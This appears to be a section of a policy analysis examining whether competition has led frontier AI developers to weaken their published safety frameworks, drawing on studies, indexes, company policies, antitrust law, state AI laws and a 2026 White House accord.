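*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of the companies' policies over time. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected twelve developers' published safety frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven, containing 710 commitments in all.

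A commitment could range from something the company "must" do to something it "may" do. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered one of six things: what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who was responsible, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then checked whether a reader of the company's own account of the revision, such as a change log or announcement, would have learned about the change.

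Companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75 per cent, the company weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. If a change strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others, Zhu counted it as a weakening. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70 per cent.

That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If they are included, weakenings are just under half of all material changes. But new commitments don't necessarily make up for weakened ones, since a promise to publish a report is a poor substitute for a promise to pause.

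| Company and revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver, 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
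| xAI, four revisions, 2025 to 2026 | 43 | 23 | 22 |

Some of the weakenings concern competitors directly. One is OpenAI's competitor clause, which OpenAI listed in its change log. Zhu also includes a passage in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework that allows the company to consider risk relative to competitors in deployment decisions. On Zhu's reading, Google DeepMind's permission goes beyond protection against theft.

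In March 2025, Meta replaced the file containing its framework without giving it a new version number. Zhu found that the old text covered models that matched or exceeded the most capable ones available, but the new text covered only those that exceeded them. A rival's progress could therefore take a Meta model out of the framework's scope before Meta had assessed the model's dangers.

Companies published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. In those accounts, they clearly identified only 36 per cent of the material changes. For another 34 per cent, they mentioned the general kind of commitment but not how it had changed, and they left out the remaining 30 per cent.

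Companies were vaguer about changes that weakened their safety standards than about changes that strengthened them. They failed to clearly identify 70 per cent of the weakening changes, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthening ones. But they left out similar shares of each altogether, 33 per cent of the weakening changes and 30 per cent of the strengthening ones.

Zhu alone wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, while language models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks. The models largely agreed with Zhu about whether a company had weakened a commitment. They agreed less about whether it had announced the change, because clear announcements were hard to distinguish from vague ones. Zhu also warns against assuming that a company that said nothing about a change was hiding it.

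The study is also limited as evidence about safety parity because Zhu did not record why companies made each change and the totals give every change equal weight. Dropping a promise to pause counts the same as lengthening the gap between policy reviews.

### Warnings of a collective decline

For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts used public documents, press reports and survey answers from five of the companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic had the highest average grade, a C+.

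The finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had retreated from their pause pledges is a judgement about documents, and much of the detail comes from individual reviewers. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Another noted that OpenAI had left itself room to adjust to competitors' behaviour. Reviewers also thought Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments.

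The reviewers wrote that "all the developers" had the same condition, under which strict safety practices are not required if competitors don't follow similar ones. They warned that this encourages a race to the bottom. The warning is reasonable, but "all" is an exaggeration because four of the nine companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) had no published framework that could include such a condition.

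Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. This may have made the grades harsher, but anyone can check the retreats by comparing the policies.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build in the safety controls they need. That objection concerns Mistral's own grade and is irrelevant to the other companies' retreats. In its policy, Anthropic attributes its change of approach to a "collective action problem" among developers.

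The nonprofit SaferAI had given a similar warning in December 2025. Its paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and warned that measuring risk against competitors "could enable collective weakening of standards over time". The paper did not test whether one company's weakening had led to another's, so this warning is a prediction.

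### Changes to safeguards in use

Anthropic kept its existing protections against biological weapons when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to its Risk Report from that month, these still included a bounty of up to $45,000 for anyone who found a new "universal jailbreak", a method that gets round the filters on many different questions.

Some of these protections had changed since 2025. Anthropic had tightened exemptions from its filters, giving them to individual employees of large organisations instead of to everyone there. It had put less emphasis on reviewing conversations afterwards. It had altered its filters several times to make them harder to get round and cheaper. Anthropic's list of these changes does not mention competitors, though one item is redacted.

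The protections also had a large gap. Anthropic disclosed in August that its filters had not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Comparing versions of the policy could not have revealed this. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on a public model in 2026. The public has more reason to care about these changes than about a policy's wording, but neither the gap nor the loosening is downward matching unless a rival's weaker safeguards prompted it.

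Axios reports that Anthropic also has no plans to release an internal model called Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than its best public model. Safety is only one possible reason. As thezvi notes, Model 2 may be too dangerous to release, but releasing it may also help competitors catch up, or the model may be specialised for work inside the company.

Competition is easier to see in military contracts. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement allows a wide range of military uses.

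A rival stepped in almost at once, as the no-added-risk argument predicts. Anthropic still kept its own limits, which the Future of Life Institute reports were in place that summer. Refusing also brought the company some benefit, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts.

The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also all reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. They may have been competing for contracts, but they were also under pressure from a government that wanted the technology. In any case, these bans restricted who could use the models and for what, whereas competitor clauses mostly concern protections against catastrophic misuse, theft and loss of control.

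### When better practices spread

Competition can also lead companies to copy a rival's better practices. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed within three months, Google DeepMind within eight, and Meta after 17. Bengio and colleagues report that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve.

Governments deserve some of the credit for this. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading companies pledged to develop such frameworks, and most of the twelve appeared afterwards. The European Union and California have since built frameworks into their rules. OpenAI's first version came before the summit, so Anthropic's example may have mattered more in its case. Anthropic's influence on Meta is hard to separate from the pledge's.

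The process has also been slow. A company can release several models in 17 months, and four of the nine companies in the institute's index still had no framework almost three years after Anthropic's first.

Companies that do have safety frameworks have not copied many of each other's better ideas. In SaferAI's evaluation, Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. At least one company had already made each of those commitments, so it would be hard to argue that they were all impractical.

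Several other companies strengthened their protections against biological weapons in 2025, the same year Anthropic did, which is some evidence that safeguards themselves have spread. But those companies were responding to their own test results, and developers with similar models would have gotten similar results at about the same time even if they had ignored each other.

Anthropic's influence is more plausible for research methods. The company claims that other developers widely use some of its techniques for testing and improving models' behaviour, including Petri, a free testing tool. It also says that Clio, its system for studying how people use its models, has inspired similar work elsewhere. These are Anthropic's claims about its own influence, but rivals are more likely to adopt a free tool than filters that turn away paying customers.

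Companies have matched each other's public statements more quickly. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development within days of each other in 2026, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. Each offer depended on several companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under terms that others could verify.

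Some changes are hard to classify as matching upwards or downwards. In its 2026 revision, Meta added 57 commitments, far more than any other company in Zhu's study. It also changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so it can now release such a model if safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI had moved in the same direction a year earlier. Meta may have copied a looser rule, or both companies may have concluded that safeguards had become good enough to replace a ban.

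### How much competition explains

Anthropic cited competition as the reason for the most important change, its rewrite of February 2026. That rewrite accounts for 56 of the 230 weakenings in Zhu's study, about a quarter. Attributing all 56 to competition would overstate its role, because the company also had other reasons, including the difficulty of telling when a model has become dangerous.

Companies have explained some of their other changes without mentioning rivals. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its tests from three months to six. The company explains in its version history that it had finished its latest tests three days late and wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Microsoft now plans to discuss improvements to its framework at least every twelve months instead of every six, and attributes the change to regulatory obligations.

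Cost and feasibility probably explain other changes. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that the security standard for its more dangerous models did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with special access, who are among the hardest attackers to stop. Anthropic called the revision minor, but made it in the same month that it first applied the standard to a model and so had to meet it.

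A company's stated reasons can't establish whether competition led it to weaken a safety commitment, because competition can act through pressure on cost and time. Without rivals, the company could take longer over its tests or delay a model until its security was ready. It would also be awkward for a company to admit that it had weakened a commitment in order to keep up with rivals.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, is not among the leading developers in the institute's index, but it weakened 73 per cent of the existing commitments that it materially changed, about the same share as Google DeepMind in September 2025. If competition at the frontier were the main reason companies weakened their policies, companies outside that race should have weakened theirs less. This is weak evidence because it rests on 15 changes and Naver's earlier policy is public only as a summary. It suggests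 that companies may instead have written ambitious first versions and then scaled them back once they had to follow them.

Government pressure can make a company's safeguards stricter or looser even when its rivals change nothing. The Defense Department punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the company to suspend its new model Fable 5 within days of its release. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

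AI companies also influence regulation. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that they had spent years stalling meaningful regulation and so were to blame for the race they now complain about. Anthropic is a partial exception, since it supported the California law that requires large developers to publish their frameworks. But to the extent that Tegmark is right, a company that lobbied against common rules has less excuse to blame competition when it lowers its own safety standards.

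Competition probably mattered most in ending developers' promises to pause even if their rivals did not. Such promises put a company at the greatest disadvantage when its rivals carry on, and Anthropic has publicly given this as a reason for dropping its own. Competition explains the many smaller revisions less convincingly, since they often have more ordinary causes. There is even less evidence that competition has led a developer to remove a working safeguard, because none of the known changes to Anthropic's filters or monitoring is clearly linked to a rival's weaker protections.

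## Commitments and rules that prevent downward matching

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it added an appendix of three promises about competitors. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's former one allow the company to lower its safeguards if a rival is careless. Under the appendix, Anthropic's own plan stays in force whatever its competitors do, so a rival's carelessness can at most release Anthropic from an extra duty.

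### Anthropic's promises about competitors

The table sets out the terms in Anthropic's current policy.

| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic must then do | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | No duty to delay |
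| All relevant competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make the same argument | Meet or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying as needed | No duty to delay |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could match it at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | No duty to copy it |

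A "highly capable" model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. The company may be getting close to that second condition. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But that finding alone would not trigger the promises, because Anthropic clarified in July that AI progress has to speed up compared with its past pace, not just be much faster than it would be without AI tools.

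Anthropic judges for itself whether any of the three situations applies. It names no decision-maker in the appendix, but elsewhere in the policy it assigns the job of interpreting its rules to a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer. An outside firm reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good.

Anthropic admits that it will often lack evidence about its rivals' safeguards, and in every row of the table, Anthropic has to do less when that evidence is missing. A careful rival that keeps its safeguards secret therefore has the same effect on Anthropic's obligations as a rival that has none.

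The condition that all competitors must be careful is also hard to meet. Suppose each competitor independently has an 80 per cent chance of being able to show that it has contained catastrophic risk. The chance that all of them can is 64 per cent with two relevant competitors and only about 33 per cent with five (0.8⁵).

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which one competitor is careless or secretive, which is when a developer has the most reason to lower its safety standards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but outsiders can't hold it to that.

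Where the promise to match careful rivals does apply, its wording does not make clear which rival Anthropic must match. If the rivals score 9 and 8 for safety, Anthropic might have to reach 9 or only 8. Even 8 would meet Anthropic's own standard, because the promise takes effect only if all the rivals have contained catastrophic risk. Under safety parity, by contrast, a developer matches the least safe rival, however unsafe that rival is.

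The promise to copy better safeguards is the only one of the three that applies to today's models. Suppose a rival spends $10 million on a filter that catches far more dangerous biology questions than Anthropic's does. If Anthropic could get the same result for $12 million, it would have to make a serious attempt, using whatever method it liked. It would have no such obligation if its systems were so different that the work would cost $50 million.

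Mistakes about rivals do less harm under upward matching than under parity. A developer that overrates a rival's filter wastes money trying to equal it, and one that underrates it misses an improvement but keeps the safeguards it has. Williams and Freund call the promise to match upward a valuable addition and encourage other companies to copy it. SaferAI's scores suggest that even Anthropic could adopt many practices from its rivals.

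### Whether the promises are too weak

Critics mostly object to what Anthropic gave up in exchange. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, including its aggressive biology filters and the delay to Mythos. These decisions are evidence that the company sometimes puts safety first, but they don't show that its written promises would make it do so.

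Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on what its rivals do, without giving up much. It could have committed to a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. They also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not keep the unconditional promises it has made.

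Karnofsky answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* with a general defence of flexible policies. He calls a rigid commitment a "double-edged sword" because it makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the company has predicted the future well, but harder to do the right thing if it has predicted badly. He adds that staff who find a rule unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and that burdensome rules with small benefits can turn people against safety work altogether.

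He adds that a policy can change a company's behaviour even if it isn't ironclad, because companies want to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own standards. He thinks Anthropic's models would be much easier to trick into helping with biological weapons without something like the company's policy.

That example only partly supports him. Anthropic built those filters under the old policy, which required them for models past the threshold and backed that requirement with a commitment to pause. Missing a standard also embarrasses a company only if outsiders can see it. They could with the filters, but they will find it much harder to tell whether Anthropic had "strong evidence" about its competitors and failed to act on it.

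Karnofsky also writes that he doesn't see better coordination between companies as a key goal of these policies, which may explain why the promises about competitors are so modest.

### Checks on arguments from marginal risk

Anthropic can still go ahead with a dangerous model partly because other companies' models are dangerous too. What it has done is make that argument awkward to use. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total. If it finds that the risk from systems like its own is high across the industry, and justifies continuing partly by marginal risk, its Risk Report must also cover:

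- what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its models in use or building better ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then inform the board. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report. The trust elects most of the board, so the two approvals are not entirely independent.

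A company following this procedure would have to report more than the 0.2 in a thousand that a second unguarded model added in the earlier invented figures. It would also have to admit that the total was high, explain what it knew about the lax developer's model, and describe its efforts to get governments to act. Its directors would then have to put their names to the decision.

These requirements apply only if Anthropic itself finds that the risk across the industry is "high". In its February and August risk reports, it rated the main risks "low" or "very low", and on those ratings the requirements would not have applied. Anthropic also does not define when marginal risk plays a "major role".

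A decision that relies on marginal risk doesn't automatically trigger outside review either. Anthropic requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review and must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic.

The procedure also sets no minimum level of safeguards. The board and the trust could approve a very risky model as long as Anthropic kept the promises in its own plan. OpenAI's clause sets a minimum just above the rival's level, but does not require the company to publish an account of the benefits or of its lobbying. A policy with both a minimum and that publication requirement would be harder to abuse.

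METR's original proposal for such an exception, which Karnofsky quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was stricter in that a company would have had to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying, before going ahead. It would then have told its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky says he would now tone down the language about immediate and unacceptable risk, because companies may never have such clear evidence.

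### Other ways to stop the slide

An unconditional floor is the simplest protection. In the earlier example, four developers score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and each has promised to match its least safe rival. If the developers at 9, 8 and 6 also promise never to go below 5, they drop to 5 instead of 3, and the developer at 3 rises to 5 because all its rivals are there. If every developer underrates its rivals by one point, the three with floors stay at 5 and the fourth settles at 4, whereas without floors the same error took all four to zero.

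That result is too optimistic, since a real lax developer has probably promised nothing and would stay at 3. But the others would still be at 5. They would pay for safeguards their rival does without, and how much they pay depends on how high the floor is. A floor can also become too low as models improve, so it works better as a promise about results, such as how hard the filters are to bypass, than as a list of tools.

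Anthropic's new waiting period shows how cost limits what a company will promise on its own. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, though it may lengthen the wait later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Requiring a developer to stay some margin safer than its least safe rival is less demanding than setting a high minimum standard. But the developer's standard still falls when that rival's does, even if the margin is large enough to cover the developer's errors about its rivals.

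Outside verification addresses those errors. In September, Amodei proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. In October, it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Arrangements like this could supply the evidence that conditional promises depend on. Suppose a rival had promised to be careful if others were. It would have less excuse to doubt Anthropic's care if METR could confirm it.

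However, verification can't prevent downward matching on its own. A developer that has promised parity and learns for certain that its rival scores 2 can drop to 2 without breaking its promise. Verification also requires companies to show outsiders their secrets, and the lax developer is the least likely to agree to that.

| Design | Does it stop the downward pull? | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
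| Unconditional floor | Yes, at the level of the floor | The developer pays for safeguards that rivals skip |
| Margin above the worst rival | Only if the margin exceeds its errors | Cheap, but the worst rival still sets the standard |
| Upward matching | Only together with a floor | The cost of better safeguards |
| Outside verification | No, but it makes other promises more reliable | Access to secrets, and few qualified reviewers |
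| Agreement among developers | Yes, among those that keep it | Legal risk, and rivals that don't join |

### Agreements and competition law

Developers could also agree to keep certain safeguards. Each would then know that the others were paying for them too. But the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, restricts agreements between competitors.

The legal risk is greatest for agreements about speed. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a promise among leading companies to slow development can look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Existing exemptions, including one for joint research, offer only partial protection.

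In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) reports that four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver from competition law, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. When a company promises, as Anthropic has, to be careful if all its competitors are, it makes that decision alone, but lawyers might worry that a plaintiff would present the promise as an invitation to agree.

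Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as saying people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver.

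Companies may not need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safeguards. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for one. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. The division's current head offered to meet any leading developer with a concern.

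Mondaq cites a 2014 policy statement in which the two federal competition agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Developers could probably share new ways of getting round biology filters on the same basis. But Mondaq adds that the statement doesn't necessarily settle whether developers may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

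An agreement to keep biology filters goes further than sharing information, because it commits each company to a product feature, but it does not limit how many models anyone builds or how soon. The developers in the opening case mostly need to stop each other from dropping filters, so they could avoid the hardest legal question by leaving speed out of the agreement.

Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* reports similar advice from John Bergmayer of the American advocacy group Public Knowledge. He thinks the companies created trouble for themselves by emphasising a slowdown. They could have emphasised joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, goes further and argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. Lawyers have not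 settled the matter, and in November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether coordinated slowing was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

Competition law is much less favorable to agreements that limit safety. Roger Alford, a law professor and former senior official in the same division, told Clubic that a joint decision not to deploy safety measures could expose developers to charges of fixing quality, where competitors agree not to improve their products. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for a similar agreement. They had worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required.

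If the careful and lax developers agreed that neither would have better safeguards than the other, they would be doing much the same as the carmakers. This rule would probably not stop a company that adopts safety parity on its own, because that company has made no agreement.

### What the law requires

A government can avoid these problems by imposing the same minimum on every developer. The laws that Europe, California and New York have passed mostly require developers to write down their own standards and follow them, so they don't quite set a common minimum.

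The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and they can use the code of practice to show that they do so. A company that signs the code agrees to follow a safety framework and to proceed with a model only if the risks are acceptable by criteria the company has set. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025, but the Act's duties still apply to Meta. A company that breaches them can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

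The code may allow comparisons with open models for security. A company may also treat a new model as safe because it resembles an earlier one, provided that the earlier model's risks were acceptable. Because the earlier model must be safe, this kind of comparison raises standards rather than lowering them.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. It sets no minimum strength for the safeguards and does not bar developers from basing them on what rivals do. A developer could include a clause that lets it lower its safeguards to match a competitor's, use that clause, and still comply with the law. It could also weaken the framework, as long as it published the new version with a justification within 30 days.

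In one part of the law, however, California's legislators rejected the competitor baseline. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if people can easily find it somewhere other than an AI model. The careful developer therefore couldn't argue that its model's answers about pathogens fall outside the law because the lax developer's model gives the same answers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the state legislature originally passed would have prohibited releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of how badly rivals behaved. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's.

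| Rule | Does it set a minimum level of safeguards? | Safeguards set by comparison with rivals | Does it bind a developer to its own framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Only that risks be acceptable by the company's criteria | Allowed for security, unclear for the rest | Yes, if the company signs |
| SB 53 | No | Not forbidden | Yes |
| RAISE Act | No | Not forbidden | Yes, from January 2027 |

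A law that binds developers to their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. They can write a separate, more modest document for regulators. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate document it calls a compliance framework. Calvin, as quoted by thezvi, calls that framework weaker and says it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. OpenAI also has one framework for regulators and a separate one that contains its competitor clause.

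If California enforces only the compliance framework, it can't make Anthropic keep its promises about competitors. The state may still be able to act if the company lies about those promises, because SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it.

Amodei now proposes federal legislation covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of development. thezvi reads these as minimum requirements that states could exceed. An earlier Anthropic draft bill, which leaked, would have overridden significant parts of state law. Such a bill could raise the minimum for companies in lax states while preventing strict states from requiring more.

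### The White House accord

The closest thing to a shared minimum safety standard for American AI developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers. Each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, have an internal team check whether the monitoring works, have an outside auditor check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee both checks.

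The companies added deadlines in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

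All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review notes that it creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The auditors have no deadline. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that the companies have no common auditor or testing method.

The "minimum" standards may also differ between companies. The White House statement, as quoted by CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which does not commit the six companies to the same minimum. If one company sets a much lower minimum than another, both still comply. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which governments could later turn into law. Karnofsky hoped for something like this in 2023, when he thought companies' voluntary practices might become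 the minimum for regulation.

Several important companies are missing from the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. None of the Chinese companies that make the strongest open-weight models signed either.

The auditors' task is also limited to assessing whether a company's controls work as the company intends. The lax developer in the opening case could sign the accord, hire an auditor and pass with its current weak safeguards, as long as they worked as it intended.
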